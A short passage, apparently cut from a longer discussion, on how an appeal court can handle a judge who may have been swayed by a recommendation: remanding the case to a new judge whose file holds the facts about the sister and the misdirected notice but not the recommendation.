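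The judge may reply that she changed her mind because she looked again at the missed hearings, and that the recommendation did not influence her. That may be true, and nothing in the record can disprove it. The appeal court can send the case to another judge without deciding whether to believe her. The new judge's file would include the information about the sister and the misdirected notice, but not the recommendation.
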